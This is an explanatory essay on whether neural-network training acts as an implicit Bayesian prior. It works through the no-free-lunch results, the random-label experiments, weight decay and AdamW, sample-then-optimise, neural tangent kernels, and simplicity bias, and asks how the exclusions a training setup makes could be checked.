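# Neural network training as an implicit prior, and how its guarantees could be checked

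## What are a prior and an inductive bias?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples, such as photographs with the right labels or stretches of text with the word that comes next. A network of ordinary size can compute a vast number of functions that agree with the same examples but differ on other inputs. Most of these functions give useless answers on those other inputs, yet standard training tends to arrive at one that gives good answers.

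A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit its examples. Statistics has a similar but stricter notion, the *prior*, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses that the statistician fixes before seeing the data. Many researchers say that a training setup has an *implicit prior*, meaning that it behaves as if it had started from a distribution that favours simple functions, although nobody wrote that distribution down.

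### Bayes' rule on eight inputs

A function that reads three bits and returns one has 2³ = 8 possible inputs, from 000 to 111. It may return 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Each is a *hypothesis*, a candidate for the rule behind the data. Suppose a learner has seen the correct output for six of the inputs, all except 011 and 110, and each output equals the first bit. The data rule out 252 of the functions and leave four, one for each way of assigning outputs to the two unseen inputs.

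A Bayesian learner needs a prior P(f) over the functions and a *likelihood* P(D | f), the probability that function f gives to the data D. Here the likelihood is 1 for the four survivors and 0 for all the others. (If one label in ten were a misprint, the likelihood would come in degrees: about 0.53 for a function that matches all six labels and 0.06 for one that misses a single label.) Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales:

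P(f | D) = P(D | f) · P(f) / P(D)

The result is the *posterior*, the prior reweighted by how well each hypothesis predicted the data. The denominator P(D), known as the marginal likelihood, is the sum of P(D | f) · P(f) over all functions, and for the moment it only makes the posterior add up to one. To predict the output y on a new input x, the learner does not have to settle on a single function. It averages over all of them, in proportion to their posterior probability:

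P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, f) · P(f | D), summed over all f

The relative probabilities of the four remaining functions now depend only on the prior. The table compares a uniform prior, which gives every function 1/256, with one that gives 1/4 to "copy the first bit" and 1/64 to each of the other three remaining functions.

| Surviving function | Output on 011 | Output on 110 | Posterior from the uniform prior | Posterior from the biased prior |
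|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 16/19 |
| Copy, except on 110 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/19 |
| Copy, except on 011 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/19 |
| Copy, except on both | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/19 |

With the uniform prior, two of the four functions return 0 on 011 and two return 1, so the prediction is 50%, and the same goes for 110. Six examples that all fit a rule have therefore taught the learner nothing about the other two inputs. The biased prior gives the four functions probabilities of 16/64, 1/64, 1/64 and 1/64, which total 19/64. Dividing by that total gives the copying rule a probability of 16/19. One of the other functions also agrees with the rule on 011, so the probability that 011 follows the rule is 17/19, or about 89%. The remaining 45/64 of the prior was on functions that the data ruled out, and how it was divided among them doesn't affect the prediction.

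Sampling from the prior gives the same number, and this method will matter for networks. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, describe how to approximate a posterior average by drawing hypotheses at random from the prior and weighting each draw by its likelihood. When the likelihood is 0 or 1, this means discarding every draw that doesn't fit the data. Of 6,400 draws from the biased prior, about 1,600 would be the copying rule, 100 would be each of the other three hypotheses that fit, and 4,500 would be discarded. Of the 1,900 left, 1,700 agree with the copying rule on 011, which is again 17/19.

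### Why a learner needs a preference

The uniform prior fails in larger problems as well as in the small example. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short proof for any finite set of inputs and any finite set of labels. If every function is equally probable, then each label for an input outside the training data has probability 1 divided by the number of labels, both before and after seeing the data. No learning method can do better than guessing on average, because the training data give no information about the labels of unseen inputs. This is a version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. According to the summary of Wolpert's and Schaffer's classic 1990s results in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all two-class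 problems.

To generalise, a learner needs a preference among the functions that fit the data, and the world has to suit that preference. A learner with no preference will guess on unseen inputs, however orderly the world is. But if all functions are equally likely to be true, no preference helps. In the three-bit case, a learner that always bets on the copying rule gets both unseen inputs right if that rule is true, one right if either of the two middle functions in the table is true, and none right if the last one is true. If the four functions are equally likely, it averages one out of two, the same as a coin. If the copying rule were true, a learner with a prior of 1/4 on "copy, except on both" would have been just as confident as the biased learner above, but wrong on both inputs.

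Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, ran the first half of this as an experiment. They used functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs, and gave the learners the outputs for 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any training set of this size. A learner that picked one of those functions at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, even when the true function was simple.

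A preference for simplicity is usually thought to suit the actual world. Simplicity is usually measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones and that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, objects that "shortest program" has no meaning until someone chooses a programming language, and that a suitable choice can rank any finite set of hypotheses in any order. Lattimore and Hutter accept that the choice matters a good deal in tiny examples, but argue that its effects disappear above about a thousand inputs if the language is "natural". This is probably true in practice, but deciding which languages are "natural" requires the same judgement that Muhlstein says has no neutral basis.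 A preference for simplicity therefore has to be justified by how well it performs, like any other preference.

A learner with the right preference can still generalize badly if its training data are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter consider functions of four bits where the truth is again "copy the first bit", and a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits. If it is trained on the eight inputs that begin with 0, all the labels are 0, so it chooses "always 0" and is wrong on all eight inputs that begin with 1. If the training inputs had been chosen by coin tosses, it would very probably have found the rule.

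### The random-label experiment

For a long time, the standard explanation of generalisation relied on the class of functions being small, without assuming any preference among the functions in it. If a model can compute only a few functions, and one of them fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck. Theorists measured the size of a class with quantities such as the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can fit under every possible labelling.

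Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this explanation does not work for neural networks. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, with a random one and trained standard image networks without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, fitted the random labels perfectly. It scored 9.78% on fresh images, about the 10% expected from guessing. Trained the same way on the true labels, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, but scored 85.75% on fresh images. Networks also fitted the CIFAR-10 training set when its images were replaced with pure noise. On ImageNet, which has well over a million images in a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

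Only the labels changed between the two runs on CIFAR-10. The class of functions was the same size in both, so its size cannot explain why one network generalised and the other did not. With hindsight, it is not surprising that the class is so large. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n data points of dimension d, which comes to roughly 102,000 weights for their CIFAR-10 images.

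They also tested whether regularisers explained the generalisation. A *regulariser* is something the designer adds to training to discourage overfitting, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, or data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped copies of the images. With both, the small Inception network scored 89.05% on true labels, about three points more than without them. The gap was wider on ImageNet, 77.84% against 59.80%, but even the lower score was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. (AlexNet, another image network, was an exception on the random labels, which it failed to fit with weight decay on.) Regularisers helped, but most of the generalisation was there without them.

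Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with only some of the labels corrupted. The networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and their error on new images rose gradually with the share of corrupted labels. So a network can memorise wrong labels and still learn the pattern in the correct ones. They concluded that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such large models are simple.

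Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the mystery was overstated. He reproduces the experiment with partly corrupted labels using a Gaussian process, a model that consists of an explicit prior over functions. It too fits all the labels, including the bad ones, and its performance on fresh images also declines steadily as more labels are corrupted. He concludes that theories that weight hypotheses by a prior could explain these results all along, and that only theories that count hypotheses could not. That seems right, but his result shows only that a prior is enough to produce the pattern, not that a trained network has one.

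Wilson distinguishes between hard and soft biases. A hard bias removes functions from the class, as when a designer allows a model only straight lines, while a soft bias keeps them but makes them less favoured. His example of a soft bias is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. The model fits a line if the data lie on one, but can still fit a curve if they don't. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on what language models can teach linguists, makes the same point about large networks, where soft constraints within the hypothesis space matter more than its outer limits.

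In Bayesian terms, a hard bias assigns some hypotheses a prior probability of exactly zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Muhlstein notes that a learner with a hard bias could not discover that its starting assumption was mistaken, no matter how much data it saw. A soft bias assigns hypotheses a low but nonzero probability, so enough data can overcome it.

### Weights and functions

So far the prior has been a distribution over functions, but nobody who trains a network writes one down. The programmer instead specifies a distribution over *weights*, called the *initialisation distribution*. Before training, the computer draws every weight at random from it, often using a bell curve around zero. This determines a distribution over functions, because each setting of the weights computes some function. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting to its function, and it is many-to-one.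 For example, swapping two units in the same middle layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

In the three-bit example, suppose a device has 64 equally likely settings. Sixteen of them make it copy the first bit, one setting produces each of the other three functions that fit the data, and the remaining 45 produce functions that the data refute. Although the settings are equally likely, the distribution over functions is the biased prior from the table, with 1/4 on the copying rule and 1/64 on each rival. No one chose this bias; it arises because more settings produce the copying rule than any rival. Someone who picks settings at random until the device fits the six examples will end up with the copying rule 16 times out of 19 on average.

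For a real network, Mingard and colleagues define the prior probability P(f) in just this way, as the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights θ computes f] · p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the initialisation distribution, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A distribution that looks neutral over weights may therefore be far from neutral over functions, which determine the predictions. Wilson gives the example of a high-order polynomial. If every coefficient has the same bell-curve prior, the resulting curves are unlikely to resemble real data, but narrowing the prior for the higher-order coefficients can make the same family of polynomials a good model of the data. Wilson says a well-known textbook concluded from the first version that polynomials of intermediate order are best, when the problem was the prior over the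 coefficients.

### Where a network's preference could come from

The definition of P(f) includes only the architecture and the initial draw of the weights. Actual training involves more. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, describes inductive biases as assumptions about the function made before any observation, and says that learning algorithms may have their own. Researchers suspect three main sources of such bias.

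The *architecture* is the layout of the network. It determines which functions the network can compute and what share of the possible weight settings produces each one. The *regulariser* pulls training towards some weights and away from others. The *optimiser* is the procedure that changes the weights, usually stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges them in the direction that reduces the error on a few examples. The optimiser can also favour some weights over others, even when its only task is to lower the error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with linear models that have more weights than training examples, so that infinitely many settings fit the data exactly. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and reaches an exact fit, it ends at the setting whose weights are smallest overall, although the formula it minimises contains no penalty for large weights.

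The first of two questions about all three is whether they are priors in the same sense as the 1/4 on the copying rule, so that training on data amounts to applying Bayes' rule to an existing distribution, or whether "prior" is just a loose word for any preference. Griffiths and colleagues report that many training choices can be read as implicit priors, some only in special cases. Specific tests are needed to tell which choices qualify.

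The other question is whether anyone can check what these biases rule out. Some arguments for the safety of AI systems, published in 2026, hold only if training excludes a certain dangerous kind of network. With three-bit inputs, checking would be easy, because one could list all 256 functions and read off the probability of each. With seven bits there are already about 3 × 10³⁸ functions, too many to list, and a language model's inputs are far longer than seven bits. If the bias is soft, a check could at most show that the dangerous networks are improbable, and someone would still have to measure how improbable.

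## Which parts of training are equivalent to a prior?

Bayes' rule has several properties that a preference in the loose sense can lack. Four of them can serve as tests of whether a component of training, such as a penalty on large weights, really acts as a prior:

- *Fixed in advance*: the preference does not depend on the training data.
- *Definite*: every function has a probability, which may be zero, and the probabilities add up to one. "Simpler functions are better" isn't a prior until someone says how much better.
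- *Likelihood only*: the data affect a function's probability only through how well that function predicts them. Two functions that fit equally well therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities. In the three-bit example, the copying rule was 16 times as probable as each rival before the data arrived, and 16 times as probable afterwards.
- *Order-free*: shuffling the data makes no difference, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the examples together, and multiplication works in any order.

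### The architecture and the initial weights

The architecture and the initialisation distribution together determine the prior P(f) over functions, which is fixed in advance. Whether the data then enter only through the likelihood depends on the method used to find weights that fit. *Guess and Check* draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. This produces an exact sample from the posterior, for the same reason that discarding misfits from the 6,400 draws gave the right answer earlier.

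Real training uses an optimiser instead of Guess and Check. To compare the two, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define two distributions over the functions that fit the training data. The first is the posterior, which Guess and Check samples. The second is the probability that an optimiser reaches each function from a random start. The definitions don't guarantee that the two distributions are equal, so experiments are needed to find out how close they are in ordinary networks.

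Some architectures rule out certain functions altogether. Suppose a network begins by adding its three input bits together. Its output then depends only on the number of ones, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it can compute at most 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 functions. The other 240 have probability zero, whatever distribution the weights come from. "Copy the first bit" is one of them, because it treats 100 and 001 differently, so this network could not fit the six training examples. Convolutions restrict image networks in a similar way. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so, except at the edges, it cannot treat the same patch differently in two places. Many image networks partly undo this restriction with a final layer that has separate weights for each position.

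This kind of hard exclusion is the clearest case of a prior in the whole of training. Anyone can read it off the architecture without seeing any data, and no optimiser can override it, because there are no weights that compute the excluded function. A bell curve over the weights rules out no setting, so it is only a soft bias, and an optimiser may still arrive at a function that it makes improbable. (If the outputs are real numbers, every individual function has probability zero, just as nobody is exactly 1.8 metres tall. A function is then excluded only if all the functions close to it have probability zero too.)

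### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. Griffiths and colleagues derive it from a prior. Suppose that each target t equals the network's output y plus bell-curve noise with variance σₜ², and that each weight w has a bell-curve prior with mean zero and variance σ_w². Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

log P(w | D) = −(1/2σₜ²) Σ(t − y)² − (1/2σ_w²) Σw²

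The most probable weights make this as large as possible. Multiplying by −2σₜ² turns the problem into making the following as small as possible:

Σ(t − y)² + (σₜ²/σ_w²) Σw²

The first sum is the ordinary squared error, L. The second is a penalty on large weights, usually called an L2 penalty. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then replaces each weight by

w · (1 − 2ησₜ²/σ_w²) − η · ∂L/∂w

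If the noise variance is 0.01, the prior variance is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the bracket equals 0.998. So training with weight decay is equivalent to climbing towards the peak of a posterior, and the strength of the decay corresponds to a belief about how large the weights are compared with the noise.

Even here, a programmer can change the prior unintentionally in two ways. The prior's width depends on the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate during training while keeping the decay per step constant narrows the prior. Software also tends to average the squared error over the n examples instead of summing it. A penalty coefficient λ then corresponds to a prior variance of σₜ²/(nλ), which halves when the dataset doubles. Programmers can correct for both effects.

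The problem with AdamW is harder to repair. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed shrinking all weights at the same rate in a separate operation, and called the result AdamW. They prove that no L2 coefficient reproduces this decay when the divisors differ between weights. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) states that the equivalence between weight decay and an L2 penalty also fails for plain gradient descent with momentum.

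Loshchilov and Hutter also work out what prior AdamW would need if the divisors never changed. Let sᵢ be the divisor for weight i, λ the decay per step and α the learning rate. Shrinking every weight at the same rate is then equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2α) Σ sᵢwᵢ² to the loss, which corresponds to a bell-curve prior whose variance for each weight is inversely proportional to its divisor. But the divisors do change, because they are computed from gradients, which depend on the data. AdamW would therefore need a new prior at every step, computed from the data, whereas a prior should be set before seeing the data. Practitioners use AdamW anyway, and in Loshchilov and Hutter's image experiments, decoupled decay reduced Adam's test error by 15% in relative terms.

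Loshchilov and Hutter credit Laurence Aitchison with a Bayesian reading of decoupled weight decay. It treats training as tracking the best value of each weight, which drifts as the other weights change, and the decay expresses the belief that it drifts towards zero. This is a legitimate use of Bayes' rule, but its prior describes how the optimum moves between training steps and doesn't supply a fixed distribution over functions. In a model with drift, old observations count for less than recent ones, so the result depends on the order of the data.

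### The most probable weights are not the posterior

Even where weight decay matches a Gaussian prior exactly, training searches for a single peak of the posterior, and the location of that peak depends on how the programmer writes down the model. For example, a positive quantity w might have a posterior in which log w follows a standard normal distribution. A program that stores log w finds the peak at log w = 0, which gives w = 1, while a program that stores w itself finds the peak at about w = 0.37. Both programs use the same distribution, in which w exceeds 1 with probability one half. The peaks differ because a peak is a maximum of probability per unit length, and taking logarithms stretches some lengths more than others.

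The same Gaussian prior on weights can favour different functions depending on how the network parametrises them. This comes up often because there are many ways to parametrise the same function. For example, a linear model might store a coefficient c directly, or as a product u · v of two weights in successive layers. Weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights, penalises c² when c is stored directly. With the product, the smallest possible value of u² + v² for a given c is 2|c|, so weight decay effectively penalises |c|, which tends to push small coefficients to exactly zero.

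The most probable setting also doesn't reflect how many settings compute the same function. On the imaginary device with 64 equally likely settings, the nineteen that fit tie for most probable. The posterior over functions still favours the copying rule, because more of those nineteen settings compute it than any other function. If the bias of real networks comes from some functions having many more settings than others, looking only at the most probable setting will miss it.

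### When gradient descent samples the posterior exactly

In one case, ordinary training produces posterior samples without any penalty. The model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results, and it has more weights than training examples. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of model as an illustration.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, explain which solution gradient descent reaches in a linear model. For each example, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of that example's input, so every step moves the weights along directions that the training inputs span. The training data determine the final weights' component along those directions. The component at right angles has no effect on the training outputs and keeps its starting value. Training therefore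 ends at the exact fit nearest to the starting weights, because reaching any other would also require movement at right angles. The step size and choice of mini-batches don't affect this result, as long as training converges to an exact fit.

If the starting weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with the same variance for every weight, the two parts are independent. Bayesian conditioning on noiseless data then sets the part along the inputs to its required value and leaves the distribution of the other part unchanged. Gradient descent does the same to every draw, so the trained weights are an exact sample from the posterior.

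The technique is called *sample-then-optimise*, and it extends to noisy data. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) draws random noise as well as a random start, then minimises a squared error plus a penalty on the distance from that start. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that this is equivalent to drawing from the prior and adding a correction.

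The result of gradient descent on this model can depend on the order of the data if training uses each example only once, but not if it runs to convergence. Suppose one example has input (1, 1) and target 2, another has input (1, 0) and target 0, and a learner starts with weights (0, 0) and visits each example once, taking a step large enough to fit it exactly. In this order, the weights move to (1, 1) and then to (0, 1). In the reverse order, they stay at (0, 0) and then move to (1, 1). Repeated passes in either order converge to (0, 2), the only point in the posterior.

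### Two weights and one example

The optimiser can change the prior even in a model with two weights and one training example. The input is (1, 1) and the target is 2, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always moves both weights by the same amount and stops at (1, 1). The trained model then predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0).

Next, let the first weight take steps four times as large as the second, with the architecture, data, loss and starting point unchanged. Both weights still have the same gradient, so they move in the ratio 4 to 1 and stop at (1.6, 0.4), which gives a prediction of 1.6 on (1, 0). By Gunasekar and colleagues' general theorem, the end point is still the nearest fitting solution, but with distance measured by w₁²/4 + w₂². The optimiser has changed the effective prior to one that gives the first weight a variance of 4 and the second a variance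 of 1, since a Bayesian with that prior would have (1.6, 0.4) as the posterior mean.

With random starting weights, the spread of the predictions matters too. The table compares four combinations, and each row describes the distribution of trained predictions on (1, 0).

| Variances of the starting weights | Step sizes | Mean prediction | Variance | Posterior of some prior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
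| 1 and 1 | equal | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, variances 1 and 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Yes, variances 4 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.6 | 0.68 | No |
| 4 and 1 | equal | 1 | 1.25 | No |

The "no" answers hold for every possible prior, not only bell curves, as long as the same prior has to work for every dataset. In one example, both weights have a starting variance of 1 and their step sizes are in the ratio 4 to 1. Whatever the target, training on the input (1, 0) alone leaves the second weight as drawn, and training on (0, 1) alone leaves the first as drawn. The only prior that gives both results is the starting distribution. But for the input (1, 1), that prior's posterior for the first weight has mean 1 and variance 0.5, while training gives mean 1.6 and variance 0.68. When the starting variances and step sizes don't match, the trained model behaves as if its prior depended on which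 inputs it had seen.

Other optimisers can also break the correspondence. *Mirror descent* generalises gradient descent by measuring distance with a function called a potential, and it too ends at the fitting solution nearest to its start, as measured by that potential. *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) adds that rewriting the model in different parameters leaves this end point unchanged, though it can move the peak of a posterior. *Natural gradient descent* behaves in the same way if its steps are infinitely small, but Gunasekar and colleagues show that it can end somewhere else with steps of ordinary size. After one finite step followed by infinitely small ones, it reaches the solution nearest to where the first step landed, which depends partly on the data.

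### Early stopping

Programmers often stop training before the model fits the data exactly, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. Griffiths and colleagues describe this as equivalent, in special cases, to an L2 penalty proportional to 1/t, where t is the training time. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) works out how close the match is for linear models whose weights start at zero and are updated in infinitely small steps.

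They compare early stopping with *ridge regression*, which is least squares with an L2 penalty of strength λ. Both methods shrink the full least-squares fit, more strongly in directions where the training inputs vary little. Along a direction where the inputs have variance s, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the fit, and stopping at time t keeps 1 − e^(−ts). The table uses t = λ = 1, and its last column gives the penalty at which ridge regression would exactly match early stopping.

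| Input variance s | Fraction kept by ridge | Fraction kept by early stopping | Penalty needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |

No single penalty works for all three directions, and Ali and colleagues point out that no rule for choosing λ from t can make the two methods agree. They do find an exact equivalent, a penalty of s/(e^(ts) − 1) in each direction, which again corresponds to a bell-curve prior. However, its variances depend on how the training inputs are spread out, so the prior changes when new inputs arrive and isn't fixed in advance. This is a milder violation than AdamW's because the variances don't depend on the labels.

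The mismatch has little effect on accuracy. Ali and colleagues prove that with λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any inputs. If the true weights come from a distribution with equal variance in every direction and each method uses its best setting, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. It can't fall below 1 because ridge regression at its best setting is the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior. In this setting, early stopping approximates a prior well enough for someone who cares only about average error.

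When the weights start somewhere other than zero, Griffiths and colleagues describe early stopping as a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights, again under certain conditions. They use this to interpret *meta-learning*, in which a programmer first trains the starting weights on many related tasks. The data from those earlier tasks set the mean of the prior for the next task. This is proper in Bayesian terms because the prior still comes before the new data.

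### Infinitely wide networks

The exact results so far concern models that are linear in their weights. Networks are not, but some very wide ones come close.

The output of a network is a sum of contributions from the units in its last hidden layer. If the weights are random and there are many units, the central limit theorem implies that this sum approximately follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Griffiths and colleagues cite Radford Neal's 1993 proof that, with infinitely many hidden units, the distribution over functions becomes a *Gaussian process*. The outputs on any finite set of inputs then have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a function K(x, x′), called the kernel, gives the covariance between the outputs on any two inputs. So for an infinitely wide network, the prior implied by the architecture and initial weights can be written down explicitly, and for squared error,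 so can the posterior.

Gradient descent doesn't sample that posterior, though. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain why. As the width grows, and with a suitable scaling of the weights, training comes to act on the network as it would on a linear model. A second kernel Θ(x, x′), the *neural tangent kernel*, describes how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x, and in the limit it stays constant throughout training. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their targets and f₀ for the function that the network computes before training. The fully trained network then computes

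f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

The random start f₀ has covariance K, but the correction uses Θ. He and colleagues report, from earlier work by Jaehoon Lee and others, that the result is a posterior sample only if one kernel is a multiple of the other. This isn't so in ordinary networks, because K equals the last layer's contribution to Θ, and Θ also contains the contributions of all the earlier layers. The same mismatch occurs in the example with starting variances of 1 and 1 and step sizes in the ratio 4 to 1. Their formula for the variance of the trained predictions gives 0.68 there, as in the table.

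There are two ways to restore the match. One is to train only the last layer, which gives exact samples from the posterior of the original Gaussian process but leaves the earlier layers random and untrained. The other, proposed by He and colleagues, is to train every layer after adding a fixed random function to each network, with exactly the variance that the network lacks at the start. In the two-weight example, this would mean adding a fixed random number with variance 3 to the first weight. The starting variances become 4 and 1, which match the steps, and the variance of the prediction rises to 0.8. He and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, networks modified in this way give more cautious predictions than ordinary ones. The modification takes little extra computation, but it changes the prior. The networks now sample a posterior for the kernel Θ instead of K, the kernel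 of the untrained network's own prior.

The tangent kernel of a network of ordinary width changes during training. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) offers a Bayesian interpretation that still applies when the kernel changes. Any network is approximately linear in its weights close to their current values, so one can interpret each gradient step as making that linear approximation and then moving to the most probable weights under a Bayesian model built around it. The paper calls this model "questionable". The model needs a new prior at every step, centred on weights that earlier data have already moved, so it gives a Bayesian account of each step but not of the whole run.

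### A case that no norm can explain

The smallest-weights result for linear models does not, in general, carry over to networks, even with a measure of size chosen to suit each architecture. Razin and Cohen (2020) proved this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*; many theorists had hoped the result would carry over. A *norm* is a measure of size that doubles when every number doubles and meets a few other conditions.

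Their example is a two-by-two table of numbers with one missing. The top right and bottom left are 1, the bottom right is 0, and any value x in the top left fits. The model represents the table as a product of two or more matrices, which makes it a network with several layers and no nonlinear steps. Training starts near zero and takes infinitely small steps. If training minimised the sum of the squares of the entries, or another of the usual norms, it would choose x = 0. Minimising any norm would keep x within a bounded range.

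The determinant of the table is x times the bottom-right number, minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen show that its sign never changes during training, and that for many common ways of drawing the starting weights it is positive half the time. Every table that fits the data has a determinant of −1, so when the determinant starts positive, training can approach a fit but never reach one. As the top-right and bottom-left numbers approach 1, x times the bottom-right number has to stay above about 1. When the bottom-right number is 0.01, x must be at least about 100, and x grows without limit as the error goes to zero. Every norm of the table grows with it. The *rank*, roughly the number of independent rows, falls because the table comes ever closer to one whose rows are multiples of each other.

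Nothing in the example has to be infinite. If the bottom-right target is 0.01 instead of 0, an exact fit exists, and x must still be above 100 in half the runs. The fit with the smallest sum of squares has x close to 0.

Razin and Cohen's theorem is about norms, but a prior doesn't have to be built from a norm. It could favour low rank directly, which is roughly how they suggest thinking about these models, and their experiments also found a tendency towards low rank in a class of nonlinear networks. But the version with a target of 0 is a problem for priors in general. Given the three known numbers, the posterior from any ordinary prior is a distribution over finite values of x. If training drives the error to zero, x goes to infinity in half of the runs, which no such posterior can match.

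### Nearest to the prior, by a different measure of distance

A more recent theorem shows that training can act much like a prior, though again for models that are linear in their weights. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) train a bell curve over the weights, with an adjustable centre and spread. The standard method, variational inference, minimises the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Wenger and colleagues drop the penalty, start with the bell curve equal to the prior, and run gradient descent on the expected loss alone. They prove that training then ends at the distribution closest to the prior among those that fit the data exactly. They measure closeness by *2-Wasserstein distance*, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

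The prior still matters after its penalty has gone, because training starts from it. Whether the outcome is a Bayesian posterior depends on the prior's shape. Wenger and colleagues show that their method gives the same distribution as drawing many linear models from the prior and training each separately. If the prior has the same variance in every direction, this procedure is sample-then-optimise and gives exactly the posterior. If the variances are 4 and 1 and the step sizes are equal, it gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25 (the last row of the two-weight table), whereas Bayes' rule gives a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.8. The results differ because the Wasserstein distance penalises movement equally in every direction, while Bayes' rule penalises it less where the prior is wide. Wenger and colleagues call the method *generalised* variational inference. The qualifier is needed because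 the data do not enter only through the likelihood, although the starting distribution is fixed in advance.

This is consistent with Razin and Cohen's result, because their model multiplies its weights together and so isn't linear in them. Wenger and colleagues expect the implicit bias of deep networks to be more complex than their theorem describes. They also note that giving each layer its own learning rate, a common practice, amounts to choosing a different parametrisation, which changes the bias just as the unequal steps did with two weights. Their experiments use image networks with a bell curve over the weights of the first and last layers. These networks had test errors similar to those of most competing methods, though separately trained ensembles were more accurate. On corrupted images, the networks' uncertainty estimates were better than the ensembles'. That is a good reason to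 use the method, but it doesn't show which distance from the prior, if any, a deep network's training keeps small.

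## How strongly does an untrained architecture favour simple functions?

The architecture and the initialisation distribution determine the prior P(f) before any training. For a small network, P(f) is easy to estimate. A program repeatedly draws the weights and runs the network on every possible input, and the estimate is the share of draws that produce f.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random weights 100 million times for a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one output bit. A ReLU passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Each function the network computes can be written as a string of 128 bits, one output for each possible input. Some functions came up many times, whereas 100 million draws would almost certainly have given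 100 million different functions if all 2¹²⁸ were equally probable. The estimated probabilities spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can show. Drawing the weights from other distributions made little difference.

Sampling can show that a function is common, but it can't measure how rare an uncommon function is. A function that appears once in 100 million draws gets an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸, although its true probability may be smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore left such functions out of their plots.

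### The simplicity-bias bound

The functions that came up often were all simple. The pattern agrees with a bound that Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had proposed for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(b − a·K(f)), approximately

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity, in bits, of the function's string of outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network and on how one measures complexity, but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

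The bound follows from a counting argument, a simpler version of a theorem by Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin. Suppose f has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on each draw. At most 1,000 functions can be at least as probable as f, because probabilities add up to one. A program that contains a description of the network could list all functions from most to least probable, and the position of f in that list would identify it. A position up to 1,000 takes about ten bits to specify, and the program adds a fixed number of bits. In general, K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant, which is the bound with a = 1.

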